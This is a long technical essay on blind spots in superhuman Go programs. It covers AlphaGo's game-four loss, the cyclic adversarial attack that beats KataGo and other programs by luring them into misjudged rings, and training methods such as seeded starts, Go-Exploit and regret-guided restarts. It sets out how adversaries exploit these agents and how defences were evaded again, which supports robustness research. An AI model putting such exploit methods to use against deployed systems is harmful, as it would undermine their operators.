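AlphaGo had won the first three games, and so the match, before the fourth began on 13 March 2016. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, records that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78 Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. Commentators called the move brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180.

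The mistake took some time to show up in AlphaGo's evaluation. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes messages from Hassabis reporting the value network's output. The network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and the estimate plunged only at move 87. AlphaGo played the odd-numbered moves, so it made four moves, from 79 to 85, before the estimate fell.

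KataGo's error about large rings lasts much longer than AlphaGo's error did. Wang and colleagues found that in games KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. AlphaGo's error was milder by that measure, but a game against a person who happens upon a weakness is a much less demanding test than an adversary trained against the agent for a million games.

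### Moves 37 and 78

DeepMind's summary of the match, which Google published, gives move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It gives the same odds for a human playing move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo's most celebrated move. The summary doesn't name the network behind these estimates, but they presumably came from the policy network trained to predict human moves. A mid-game position has around 200 or more legal moves, and 200 moves with these odds would share only 2% of the probability. Move 78 was therefore one of many moves to which the network gave a very low probability of being played by a human.

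Odds that low delay the search. In AlphaGo the bonus for trying a move was proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and n is the number of visits it has had. Suppose Lee has one natural reply with a probability of 30%, and that the search rates the two replies as equally good so far. The bonuses are equal when

0.3 / (1 + n) = 0.0001 / (1 + 0)

which gives n = 2,999. The search would visit the natural reply about 3,000 times before it tried the wedge once. AlphaGo could afford that many visits in the position on the board, but while it was choosing its earlier moves, the position before move 78 was several moves down the tree and received only a small share of them.

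The low odds explain how AlphaGo could fail to anticipate the wedge, but they don't explain the rest of the loss. AlphaGo had played move 37 at the same odds, so its search could find a move that the policy network rated very unlikely. And once Lee had played the wedge, AlphaGo no longer had to predict it. It only had to find a good reply and evaluate the position correctly, but it did neither for several moves.

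Human games may also have contributed to that second failure. AlphaGo used one policy to suggest candidate moves and another to play positions out to the end, and both had learned from human games. If refuting the wedge takes moves that people seldom play, both policies would tend to miss the refutation. This is a guess based on AlphaGo's design, since DeepMind has not published an analysis that separates the effects of the parts.

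Move 78 does seem to have a refutation. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a page from a company that sells computer reviews of Go games, reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the move. Up to then, KataGo had trained without human games, so an agent can evidently handle this position without them. But KataGo also benefited from several years of improved methods. The page also seems to rely on KataGo's own evaluation, and KataGo has put its chance of winning above 99% in games it was about to lose.

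The wedge gives some support to two of the three views. A person found it, so human play reaches positions that a strong agent fails to anticipate. But AlphaGo had been trained on 160,000 games between strong amateurs and still gave the move almost no probability. The player who found it was one of the best in history, and he had already played three games against AlphaGo, probing for weaknesses. An ordinary archive contains few games like that.

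### What DeepMind called delusions

AlphaGo's developers knew about errors of this kind before the match. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver*, AlphaGo's lead researcher says that in about one game in five, AlphaGo misunderstood the position for tens of moves, which the team called a delusion. It seemed to play far above any human level unless it had a delusion, in which case it played far below. Silver had predicted a score of 4–1 on this basis. At that rate, the chance of at least one delusion in a five-game match is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

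According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the team's plans for the day after the loss so they could look for the fault. They went into the fifth game worried. AlphaGo soon made an exchange at moves 58 and 59, after which a group of its stones died. Hassabis quotes one commentator who thought move 48 resembled the mistake in game four. The team was convinced it was watching another delusion.

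*Game 5*, a commentary by Fan, Gu and Zhou that DeepMind hosts, reports that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had barely changed when a group of its stones died, and that the program "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". The estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to more than 70% at move 68 and 92% at move 144, and AlphaGo won. Fan Hui, who wrote the commentary, still considers the exchange foolish compared with the best move available, but the dead stones turned out to be useful elsewhere on the board.

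A move that looks absurd to experts is poor evidence of a blind spot. Game four provided much better evidence, because AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning fell sharply and it then lost. Game three shows that an unusual position does not always cause a delusion. Lee created a double ko, a pair of places where the players can keep recapturing each other's stones. Silver says no earlier Go program had handled double ko correctly, but AlphaGo did.

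Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, attributes the delusions to several sources, including "starting from the human data", the search and the learning algorithm. He therefore thinks human games helped cause AlphaGo's blind spots, the opposite of what the first view predicts. But he doesn't say how much each source contributed or give an example of a delusion that came from the human games.

### How the delusions went away

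In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says DeepMind collected 100 positions in which AlphaGo had suffered delusions and used them to test its later programs. By the end of its training, AlphaZero evaluated all 100 correctly, without any training aimed at them. Silver credits the longer process of trial and error, in which the agent predicts a win, loses and corrects itself. He also says that when the team repeated the training from new random weights, AlphaZero corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

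AlphaZero, trained only by self-play, learned to judge 100 positions that had fooled an agent that started from human games. This is evidence against the idea that self-play needs human games to reach difficult positions. If each AlphaZero run corrected the same delusions in the same order, it must have had them earlier in training, so human data cannot have been their only cause. They look more like errors that any agent of this kind makes in hard positions until it has trained for long enough.

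But the test positions were ones that AlphaGo had misjudged, which biased the test in AlphaZero's favor. Suppose two agents each misjudge 1% of all kinds of position and their errors are unrelated. If a developer collects 100 positions that the first agent misjudges and shows them to the second, the second will get about one wrong on average and has a 37% chance of getting them all right. It would then seem to have no blind spots, even though it had as many as the first. To find AlphaZero's blind spots, someone had to look for positions that AlphaZero itself misjudged.

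Timbers and colleagues later attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits per move. Silver doesn't say whether any of the 100 positions contained a large ring like those that KataGo misjudges.

DeepMind also reduced delusions in an agent that still began from human data, AlphaGo Master. It won 60 straight games against professionals. If it had lost one game in five to delusions, as the earlier version seemed likely to, the chance of that streak would have been 0.8⁶⁰, or about one in 650,000. DeepMind's changes, whatever they were, removed most of the delusions that professionals could exploit. But 60 wins are compatible with a failure in up to about 5% of games, and the professionals had no adversary to show them where to look for weaknesses.

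Silver's confidence in further self-play has a theoretical basis, but the theory makes an assumption that no Go program meets. When asked whether correcting one error might create another, he agreed that it does. He argued that the agent still makes progress, because self-improvement in a two-player game leads to perfect play if the agent can store every position separately in a table. Go has far too many positions for that, and a network can keep misjudging a rare kind of position while it improves at everything else.

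### The cyclic attack on other Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary that had beaten KataGo, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should win almost no games. On the Elo scale, these win rates correspond to a player about 475 points weaker than Leela Zero and 575 points weaker than ELF OpenGo. The adversary loses even to novices, so it is actually far weaker than that.

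The low rates might suggest that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo judge rings better than KataGo does. Wu argued that this does not follow. To win, the adversary first has to steer the game into a vulnerable ring, and then the program has to misjudge the ring until it is too late. If r is the chance of the first and m is the chance of the second once the ring exists, the adversary wins a proportion

w = r × m

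of its games. A w of 6.1% could mean that Leela Zero usually forms the ring and nearly always saves it. It could equally mean that Leela Zero forms the ring in about 6% of games and nearly always loses it.

r was probably low. The adversary's search modeled every opponent as KataGo, so it often mispredicted the moves of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. In training, the adversary had also learned only what lures KataGo, and programs differ in style. Some may happen to choose moves that make the ring harder to build.

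For a more direct check, Wu set up test positions by hand and looked at the policy and value estimates of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of the AlphaZero method. All three misjudged cyclic groups about as badly as KataGo. He thought that differences in style might explain some of the gap in win rates, but that most of it arose because the adversary had trained against KataGo and never against the others.

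Games played by people support his view, because a person can adapt to an unfamiliar opponent. FAR AI's *Human games*, a page from the research organisation behind much of this work, lists games by Kellin Pelrine, who had learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records and played without computer help. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move, a win rate about ten times the adversary's 6.1%. With only nine games, his true win rate could be between about 30% and 93%, but even 30% is well above the adversary's. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

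A bot can misjudge the ring and still win, so its win rate can hide the mistake. Pelrine played 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on KGS and won 14. In the other game, the bot misjudged the ring as badly as in its losses and he captured it as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack successfully against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai (an offshoot of Leela Zero) and FineArt, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. A video of test positions on the Chinese site Bilibili also shows FineArt and the Chinese program Golaxy misjudging cyclic groups in the same way as KataGo. For Golaxy, this is weaker evidence of vulnerability than a successful attack, because opponents might never manage to bring about such positions in a game.

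| Program | Human games in training | Evidence on cyclic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | None | Lost 6.1% of games to the adversary and six of nine to Pelrine |
| ELF OpenGo | None | Lost 3.5% of games to the adversary; people have beaten it too |
| MiniGo | None | Misjudged test positions |
| Sai | None known | People have beaten it with the attack |
| FineArt | Yes in 2017, later versions unknown | People have beaten it with the attack; misjudged test positions |
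| Golaxy | Unknown | Misjudged test positions |

The first three rows show that the blind spot is common among self-play-only agents, but not whether human games would have prevented it. FineArt and Golaxy are the programs relevant to that question.

### Where FineArt and Golaxy came from

FineArt learned from human games at first. Liu Yongsheng, who led the team, told Synced (2017) that it trained on databases of human games and by playing itself, and that its design more or less followed the original AlphaGo. He didn't say whether the human games only set the initial weights or stayed in the training data afterwards.

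FineArt also had more help from people than most agents, including help aimed at its weaknesses. By 9 March 2017 it had played 534 games against amateurs and professionals on Tencent's Fox server and lost 128 of them. Liu said that top players helped the team analyse its games, find problems and work out solutions, and the team had a professional of the highest rank as a training partner. Liu also claimed that FineArt was much better than many other programs at capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, and he credited improved methods of generating self-play data. A large ring with an enemy group inside often leads to such a race.

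We can't tell from Liu's interview what the version of FineArt that lost to the cyclic attack learned from. The interview took place about six years before the attack, and Tencent had good reason to try training from random weights after AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. If the later version was a direct descendant of the earlier one, its loss would be the best available evidence that starting from human games doesn't remove the blind spot.

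Whether Golaxy started from human games is even less clear. The program came out in 2018 and was based on an earlier one from Tsinghua University. Its developer, Jin Xing, discussed its training in a May 2019 interview. The forum user 0714952377 posted an English version as *Interview with Golaxy developer Dr. Jinxing*. Jin emphasised self-play and said that human games are limited in both number and quality. He also thought that, with equal resources, learning from human records should give a program a higher starting point, though he didn't think it mattered much in the end. He didn't say that Golaxy had started that way.

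Golaxy's small team had a practical reason to use human records. The program played 10,000 to 20,000 games against itself per day on a few dozen graphics processors, and at that rate it would need four to eight years to match the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run. But having a motive doesn't show that the team used human records, and Jin said that the company preferred to save computation through better algorithms. The developer's *Golaxy Brief Introduction* mentions transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it has learned on one task for another. It describes this only as a way to adapt to other board sizes and scoring bonuses, and does not mention human games.

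FineArt and Golaxy therefore don't settle the question. Even if it were confirmed that FineArt first trained on human games, a loss to the attack would show only that those games had not fully removed the blind spot. They might still have made it smaller. Finding out would require measuring how often the attack beats FineArt and how often it beats a similar program trained without human games.

### Networks that only imitate people

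The original AlphaGo and FineArt trained on both human games and self-play, so a failure in either program could come from either source. A human-imitation model trains only on human games, so self-play can't cause its failures. If such a model judged large rings correctly, that would show that human games contain enough information to teach an agent about them. The remaining question would be whether self-play erases what the agent learned.

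KataGo's human network is the obvious one to test on cyclic positions, but there seems to be no published test. The result might also be hard to interpret, because people had been using the cyclic attack against programs for more than a year before the network came out. If its training data includes some of those games, the network could judge cyclic positions well more because the attack was famous than because ordinary human play is varied. A careful test would use a network trained only on games from before the attack became public.

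Maia and its successor Maia-2 are less useful here. Chess has no equivalent of a ring of stones in Go, and both models predict human moves, so a blunder in a strange position may be a correct prediction that a person would blunder there. A test of their coverage would have to compare their predictions with the moves people made in such positions, not with the best moves.

A network that plays badly in all positions will also play badly in positions with rings, so its failure there would not show a specific weakness with rings. A test therefore has to compare the network's play in positions with rings to its play in similar positions without them.

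Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing one stone, and the same change would work here because the correct evaluation stays almost the same. The table applies this idea to three imaginary networks, in a position where the side with the ring is losing. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the correct value is close to −1 whether or not the ring is broken.

| Imaginary network | Value with the ring | Value with the ring broken |
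|---|---|---|
| Strong, with a blind spot | +0.98 | −0.95 |
| Strong, without a blind spot | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Weak everywhere | +0.05 | −0.05 |

When the ring is on the board, the weak network's evaluation is closer to the truth than that of the strong network with the blind spot, because the weak network's is uncertain while the strong network's is confidently wrong. This isn't evidence that the weak network has learned about rings, since its evaluation hardly changes when the ring is broken and is just as uncertain in the ordinary position. A test that reported only the error on cyclic positions would make the weak network look like an improvement.

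The policy network would need a separate test, because it might learn from human games to rescue a threatened ring while the value network still rated such rings as safe. Such an agent would do well against the current adversary but could still lose to a new one that found a way to block the connection that saves the ring.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have attacked and compared two agents that differ only in whether they began from human games. The closest pairs also differ in other ways. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, for example, used different search methods and amounts of training.

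A fair comparison would also need a new adversary for each agent. An adversary trained against the self-play-only agent would probably do worse against the human-started one because the two have different styles, as happened with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The human start would then appear to have improved the agent's judgement when it had only changed the moves that lead up to the trap. Training both adversaries with the same amount of computation would remove this bias, but the total would be large. Testing both agents on a fixed set of cyclic positions, as Wu did by hand, would take almost no computation by comparison and would measure their judgement directly.

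## What happens when self-play starts from human positions

Seeded starts begin self-play from positions in human games without copying the human moves. Later self-play can't push these positions out of the training data as long as the developer keeps supplying them. This makes seeded starts the most direct way for human games to widen coverage. Most of the practical experience with seeded starts comes from KataGo.

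### KataGo's 2020 networks

KataGo's third major training run lasted 157 days and ended in June 2020. It used no outside data for the first 117 days. KataGo's release notes, *Experimental Neural Nets*, describe how its developers then experimented with drawing on human games and other outside sources for between 5% and 10% of the data. Some of the positions served only as starting points for self-play games. Others were "hint" positions, which came with a move that might be good but that the network would not expect. The search always gave this move some of its random noise and examined it more deeply.

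In ordinary self-play, the noise falls mostly on a few random moves, so a particular surprising move seldom gets much of it. A hint ensures that the hinted move gets a large share. The search still determines whether the move is good, and the agent still plays out the rest of the game, so no human result enters the data. With plain seeded starts, the agent learns the wrong value for a position if neither side can find the move that refutes it. Hints partly make up for this weakness.

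The developers warned that the new networks weren't necessarily stronger than the last ones trained without outside positions. In pure self-play they might be slightly weaker, perhaps because they had to "spend effort" on shapes that seldom came up in games against themselves. The developers hoped the networks would handle new kinds of positions and other opponents better, but said this remained to be tested.

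The Elo ratings in KataGo's training history show little change in strength. They come from games between versions of KataGo at 1,200 visits per move, and the three columns give ratings for networks of different sizes.

| Day of the run | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117, the last day without outside data | 1529 | 1643 | 1687 |
| 129 | 1561 | 1651 | 1698 |
| 136.5 | 1547 | 1653 | 1680 |
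| 145.5 | 1539 | 1648 | 1690 |
| 157, after cuts in the learning rate | 1645 | 1908 | 1919 |

The networks gained between 3 and 10 points in the first four weeks with outside positions, whereas the 40-block network had gained 74 points in the three weeks before. The outside positions may have slowed that network down, or it may already have been near its peak strength for that learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The large gains after day 145.5, which the developers attribute to cuts in the learning rate, favour the second explanation. Without a parallel run that left out the outside positions, their effect on KataGo's strength is unknown.

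These ratings would also miss most of the benefit for coverage, because other versions of KataGo seldom play into the positions that KataGo neglects.

KataGo's developers at first described the results as mixed, with no clear gain in playing strength, but they kept using outside data in the public training run that followed. In a later project description they were more positive, reporting "mild benefits against some opponents" and noticeable benefits for analysing situations that occur in human games but not in self-play. The second benefit is what one would expect from wider coverage, but the developers give no figures for it.

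### Mi Yuting's flying dagger

One aim of the 2020 experiment was to improve KataGo's play in Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a corner opening named after a Chinese professional. *Flying dagger* is a general term in Chinese Go. The forum post *Wu Yiming's Flying Dagger* (2018) defines it as a surprise move, usually researched at length, that wins a decisive advantage if the opponent answers badly.

Mi's version begins when one player has a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each edge of a corner, and the other invades underneath it at the 3-3 point. Computers helped this early invasion gain acceptance. DeepMind (2017) lists it among AlphaGo's novelties and says that it defied conventional theory but proved sound. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Flying dagger tesujis*, suggests that the flying dagger may be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two older corner openings known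 for their difficulty. He adds that some of its lines are very hard, or outright blind spots, for AI programs that train without help.

Self-play has trouble with this opening partly because the right moves are unusual and a single mistake can decide the corner. Self-play may also produce too few examples. A player in the forum thread *3-3 invasion joseki used to be so simple* says the line is easy to avoid and should appear only if both sides want it. An agent that wrongly judged it bad for either side would therefore stop playing it. This explanation is plausible, but no one has published counts of how often the flying dagger occurred in KataGo's self-play.

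Two games against a later program provide an informal test. Researchers studying the cyclic attack built a Go program with a transformer network, and did not train it on the positions that KataGo's developers had constructed for the flying dagger opening. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates the program about as strong as the best professionals. The researchers paid the professional Ryan Li to play it twice. Li won the first game, in which he started the flying dagger at move 8. By KataGo's analysis, the program made substantial mistakes at moves 34, 36 and 38, and Li had a considerable advantage by move 61. He agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, which the program won by four points.

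Two games are very little evidence, and Li might have won the first one anyway. But the program made its mistakes where Wu's account predicts them, and it showed no sign of detecting its weakness in the opening. It let Li start the flying dagger in the first game and gave him the chance to start it again in the rematch.

The games are stronger evidence that self-play neglects the flying dagger than that seeded starts fixed the problem. Testing the second claim would require matches from flying dagger positions between KataGo networks from before and after the change. The developers released several intermediate networks so that people could trace how each kind of outside data changed the evaluation of particular positions, but this seems to have produced no systematic results.

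### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

A year earlier, Wu had tried a far more concentrated version of the same idea. *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The problem fills the whole board, with Black to play, and centres on a rare formation called a hanezeki. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones with a single liberty left, but if the opponent captures it at the wrong moment, they lose a larger race elsewhere. In ordinary games a group like that is lost, so what a program learns from them misleads it here.

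Wu described the project on the blog of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. He began with KataGo's strongest network of June 2019 and trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors. For each self-play game, the procedure was as follows:

1. With a probability of 30%, the program starts an ordinary game, so that the network does not forget normal Go.
2. Otherwise it starts from the problem. About one time in six it uses the original position, and about five times in six it uses a position from later in some variation. These variations came from human attempts at a solution and from lines that KataGo itself had preferred in the first few days.
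3. It sets the scoring bonus to the value that KataGo currently considers fair, with a little random variation, so that a loss of one or two points can cost the game.
4. KataGo plays both sides to the end and trains on the result.

About 58% of all games therefore started from positions in the middle of variations, compared with 5% to 10% of the data in the 2020 experiment. Wu had first tried an even split between games from the problem and ordinary games. He raised the problem's share partly because its games start on a half-full board, so they are short and contribute fewer positions each.

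Wu also made deeper positions in the variations less likely to be chosen, so that each move number came up about equally often. If every position has two recorded continuations, one position leads to about a thousand ten moves later. Choosing evenly among all the positions would therefore nearly always pick one where little remained to play for.

KataGo never learned which moves people thought best. During the week it rediscovered many of the known human variations, and its preferred line kept switching between them. The guzumi, one of the strangest moves people had found, appeared in that line only in the last few days. By the end KataGo was sensitive to differences of a single liberty in the main fights. It confirmed most of the surprising human tactics, found what looked like a few mistakes in the human analysis, and suggested three new moves. In the best human line, Black wins by three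 points, but KataGo's final evaluation was that White wins by one or two.

The seeds may have helped with moves like the guzumi by letting the agent learn the positions that follow a move before it learns the move itself. If some games begin after a strange move, the value network learns how those positions turn out, even while the agent would never play the move. Once the network rates the later positions correctly, a search from before the move can show that it works.

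Nobody ran the comparison that would show how much the human variations contributed. One of Wu's open questions is whether a program that always started from the original position would explore enough or get stuck. KataGo found new moves, so it wasn't confined to the human analysis. But its estimates were far off in a few lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits before it settled on the right move.

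In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says volunteers then trained KataGo on the problem for months and checked its ideas by hand. By February 2022, after about eleven months of training in total, their main line was 205 moves long and ended with White ahead by one point. Wu thinks that for a time people and the program together analysed the problem slightly better than either did alone.

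The project is the clearest case of seeded starts giving an agent a good understanding of a position it had badly misjudged. But the first week of training on this one problem was more than a third as long as the whole June run, and it's unclear whether the network became better at other hanezeki. The seeds also came from many years of human analysis, not from ordinary games, where hanezeki are extremely rare.

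### A network for the 9-by-9 board

KataGo's network for 9-by-9 boards, a size that people play for short games, used a broader mixture of seeds. Wu wanted to compile a book of the best openings at that size. The main network kept changing its mind about lines and finding refutations of its own play, so he continued its training for several months on three graphics processors, with games from many different starting positions. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists the sources:

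- professional and amateur human games
- games between top programs on a public server
- positions that the developers had identified as blind spots
- an earlier, failed opening book, which judged positions poorly but covered a great many openings
- decisive games between versions of KataGo, leaving out the draws
- games in which one side had far more computing power
- openings and patterns of handicap stones that the developers specified by hand

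In fast games from a varied set of forced openings, the new network sometimes rated as much as 200 Elo points above the main one, which corresponds to winning about 76% of games. Two strong programs that start from an empty 9-by-9 board tend to repeat a few lines, so a match without forced openings would mostly have measured how the networks play those lines.

The human games were one source among seven, and the network also trained for months on a single board size, so the 200 points are weak evidence about the effect of human games in particular. The developers' choice of sources is more informative, because they had human games and still added known blind spots, program games and even the failed book. They also expected the new network to have blind spots and to judge a small proportion of variations worse than the main network does. Wu says that many side lines in the resulting opening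 book still have doubtful evaluations.

### Go-Exploit: restarting from the agent's own positions

Human records aren't the only possible source of seeds. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, introduced a method called Go-Exploit, in which the agent restarts from positions that it has found itself. It changes AlphaZero's training loop in a few places:

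1. The program keeps an archive of positions, which at first contains only the initial one.
2. Each self-play game begins from the initial position with probability λ. Otherwise the program picks a position from the archive at random.
3. The agent varies its first few moves wherever the game begins, and otherwise plays as AlphaZero does.
4. The program adds the positions from the finished game to the archive and trains the network in the usual way.

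Another version of the method fills the archive with positions that the search examined. These extend somewhat beyond the agent's own games because they include positions that follow moves the agent considered and rejected.

Trudeau and Bowling tested four variants of Go-Exploit in Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, with 30 training runs for each. In Go, Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of its games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training. By the end it won 64% to 67%, and both methods did about equally well against a separate reference program. In Connect Four, it won 59% to 64% at the end. Go-Exploit therefore mainly helped the agent learn faster.

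Go-Exploit also visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero overall, particularly late in the game, though it visited fewer near the start. Its value network predicted results more accurately. In games that each trained agent played against itself from the empty 9-by-9 board, the mean squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for Go-Exploit.

Variety may not be the only reason Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit completed about 147 games of Go per training round, compared with 75 for AlphaZero. Go-Exploit's value network therefore had about twice as many separate results to learn from. Starting from human positions would also shorten games, so if a human-seeded agent beats an ordinary one, shorter games may be the reason.

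Trudeau and Bowling also added KataGo's methods of varying positions to AlphaZero in Connect Four. These improved learning only marginally, and much less than Go-Exploit did.

### Choosing restarts by the agent's mistakes

Go-Exploit treats every stored position alike, including the many that the agent already plays well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restart from positions where the agent's evaluation turned out to be wrong. They measure this with a quantity that they call regret. For the position s at move t of a game that ends at move T with result z, it is

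R(sₜ) = 1/(T − t) · Σᵢ (V(sᵢ) − z)²

where the sum runs over the positions from move t to the end, and V is the search's value for the move that the agent chose. Regret is high if the agent stayed wrong about the winner for a long time. Their method works like this:

1. Half of the games begin from the empty board and half from a position in a small store, which holds 100 positions in the main experiments.
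2. While the agent plays, an extra output of the network ranks the positions by how much regret they are likely to have. It ranks positions in the search trees as well as those on the board.
3. After the game, the program takes the highest-ranked position. If it occurred on the board, the program calculates its regret from the formula. If it occurred only in the search, another output of the network estimates the regret.
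4. The position enters the store if there is room, or if its regret is higher than the lowest regret there.
5. The program picks restarts with probability proportional to R¹⁰, so a position with twice the regret of another is about a thousand times as likely to come up.
6. After each game from a stored position, its new regret is the average of the old value and the latest one. Positions that the agent has mastered therefore gradually drop out.

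Tsai and colleagues rank positions by regret rather than predict exact values, which is hard because most positions have almost no regret. They compared the method with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit in three games, using small networks. The table gives the method's Elo lead at the end of training.

| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 by 9 | 76 | 96 |
| Othello, 10 by 10 | 70 | 50 |
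| Hex, 11 by 11 | 84 | 122 |

In Go and Hex, Go-Exploit finished behind ordinary AlphaZero. Tsai and colleagues think this is because random restarts are useful early on, when the agent misjudges almost everything, but mostly wasted once it plays well. (They gave each method the same number of positions, and their own took about 25% longer per round with these small networks, so the comparison slightly flatters it.)

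They then continued training a strong 9-by-9 network that already won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After 40 more rounds, regret-guided restarts raised its win rate to 78.2%, while AlphaZero and Go-Exploit barely changed it (70.2% and 69.2%).

One position from the 9-by-9 experiments is especially relevant to blind spots. White could win it only by forming a seki, or mutual standoff. The agent's win rate from that position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds. In another position that required the same idea, it rose from 47% to 85%, so the agent had apparently learned something about this kind of position rather than just memorising one board.

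But regret stays low when both sides make the same mistake. Suppose the value network rates a vulnerable ring at +0.98 for its owner. If the opponent attacks and wins, the squared error is (0.98 + 1)², or about 3.9, and the position is a strong candidate for the store. If the opponent never attacks because it also rates the ring as safe, the owner wins and the squared error is (0.98 − 1)², or 0.0004, as low as if the program had mastered the position.

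### KataGo's handicaps and unequal searches

A developer can also make the two sides unequal. Wu writes that in KataGo's 2019 training, Black got extra moves at the start of 5% of games, up to three on a full-size board. In 90% of these games, the program raised White's scoring bonus to compensate. The bonus also varied in other games, usually by about a point but much more widely in 5% of cases. Wu expected these settings to have only a limited effect on strength.

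The next run went further. Wu explained the idea on a forum, as lightvector, in *KataGo new run*. In a small share of games:

1. One side gets a large search and the other a small one.
2. The side with the large search starts at a disadvantage, either because the opponent has handicap stones or because the scoring bonus is heavily against it.
3. An extra input tells the network which side it is playing.
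4. Both sides try to win, and the network learns from the result as usual.

The stronger side learns that complications help it, and the weaker side learns to keep the game simple. As a result, KataGo stopped opening handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, though it still favored that invasion in even games. Wu guessed that the invasion settles the corners too quickly and makes the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

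These games give KataGo the kind of experience that AlphaGo got from the handicap games in its human records. But the weaker side was still a strong player that never made a bad move on purpose, so the method adds few positions that only weak or eccentric players would create.

### What human positions add

The methods that use no human games all depend, to some degree, on the moves the agent is already likely to play. Go-Exploit can restart only from positions that the agent has played or searched. Suppose the agent has once played the first half of the ten-move line described earlier, in which it would make each move one time in twenty, and the archive holds a million positions. A later game has a one in a million chance of starting from that halfway point, and then a 0.05⁵, or one in 3.2 million, chance of completing the line. The combined chance is about one in three trillion, hardly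 better than the one in ten trillion from an empty board. If a human game contains the line, self-play can start directly from the finished position.

People also supply positions for reasons unrelated to the agent's errors. They studied the hanezeki because it was beautiful and difficult, and played the flying dagger because they thought it would win. In both cases they reached positions that programs misjudged, without needing to know that beforehand. A regret score, by contrast, needs at least one self-play game in which the mistake shows.

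However, starting some self-play games from human positions did not protect KataGo from the cyclic attack. The network that the adversary beat in 2022 came from the public training run, which continued from the 2020 networks and kept using outside positions. All the moves and results it trained on still came from self-play, but its training was no longer strictly free of human games. Its defeat is therefore some evidence that ordinary human positions, at least in small amounts, do not fix this weakness.

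Few self-play games started from human games with large vulnerable rings. If 10% of self-play games start from human positions, and one human game in a thousand contains such a ring, at most 0.01% of self-play games start from a human game with one. Many of those would start before the ring had formed. When the developers later added cyclic positions on purpose, they began with eight times that 0.01% share.

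Go-Exploit makes it simple to measure what human positions contribute. A developer could fill one agent's archive with human positions and another's with positions from its own games, keep the number and length of games the same, and then train a new adversary against each agent. No such experiment appears to have been published. Trudeau and Bowling measured playing strength on small boards, as did Tsai and colleagues, and KataGo's developers changed several things in a single run.

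## Whether training on the missing positions removes the weakness

Human games can fix a blind spot only if missing positions caused it. Researchers have tested this fairly directly by training Go programs on the positions that self-play neglects, in far larger numbers than an archive of human games would supply, and then attacking the programs again. If an agent still fails after this training, human games with the same kinds of positions would probably not have been enough either.

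### KataGo's cyclic seeds

Wu made the first attempt in December 2022, when he had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. Wang and colleagues report that he chose the positions from their adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting versions by hand. Two versions might show the same group with different numbers of liberties, or of eyes that look false but are real. A network that miscounts the liberties will tend to give both versions the same value, so if the results differ, it must be wrong about one of them. This gives training an error to correct, which ordinary games with rings seldom do.

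The original adversary soon won far less often. Just before the change, it had won all 50 of its games against a KataGo network at 200 visits per move. Against a network of the same size from May 2023, it won none of 50 games at 32 visits per move, and only 119 of 2,050 when KataGo played without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, against the defended networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), about half as much as its original training. The adversary then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in the sample game the ring was midway along one side of the board instead of in a corner. The extra training also lowered its win rate against the undefended 2022 network from 97% to 56%. It had apparently switched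 to rings that the seeds covered badly and become worse at its old method.

### New seeds and new rings

KataGo's developers kept adding cyclic positions, including some that online players had found, until they made up the starts of a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two of the resulting networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

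By December 2023 the seeds had supplied far more rings than human records could. KataGo's self-play had produced 872 million training positions since the last network without cyclic seeds, or some 17 million games at about 50 positions per game, the average on KataGo's training site. Even at the initial rate of 0.08%, almost 14,000 of those games would have started from cyclic positions. The half a million games in *Joe's Go Database* contain at most 516 vulnerable rings, by Wu's estimate of how often they occur.

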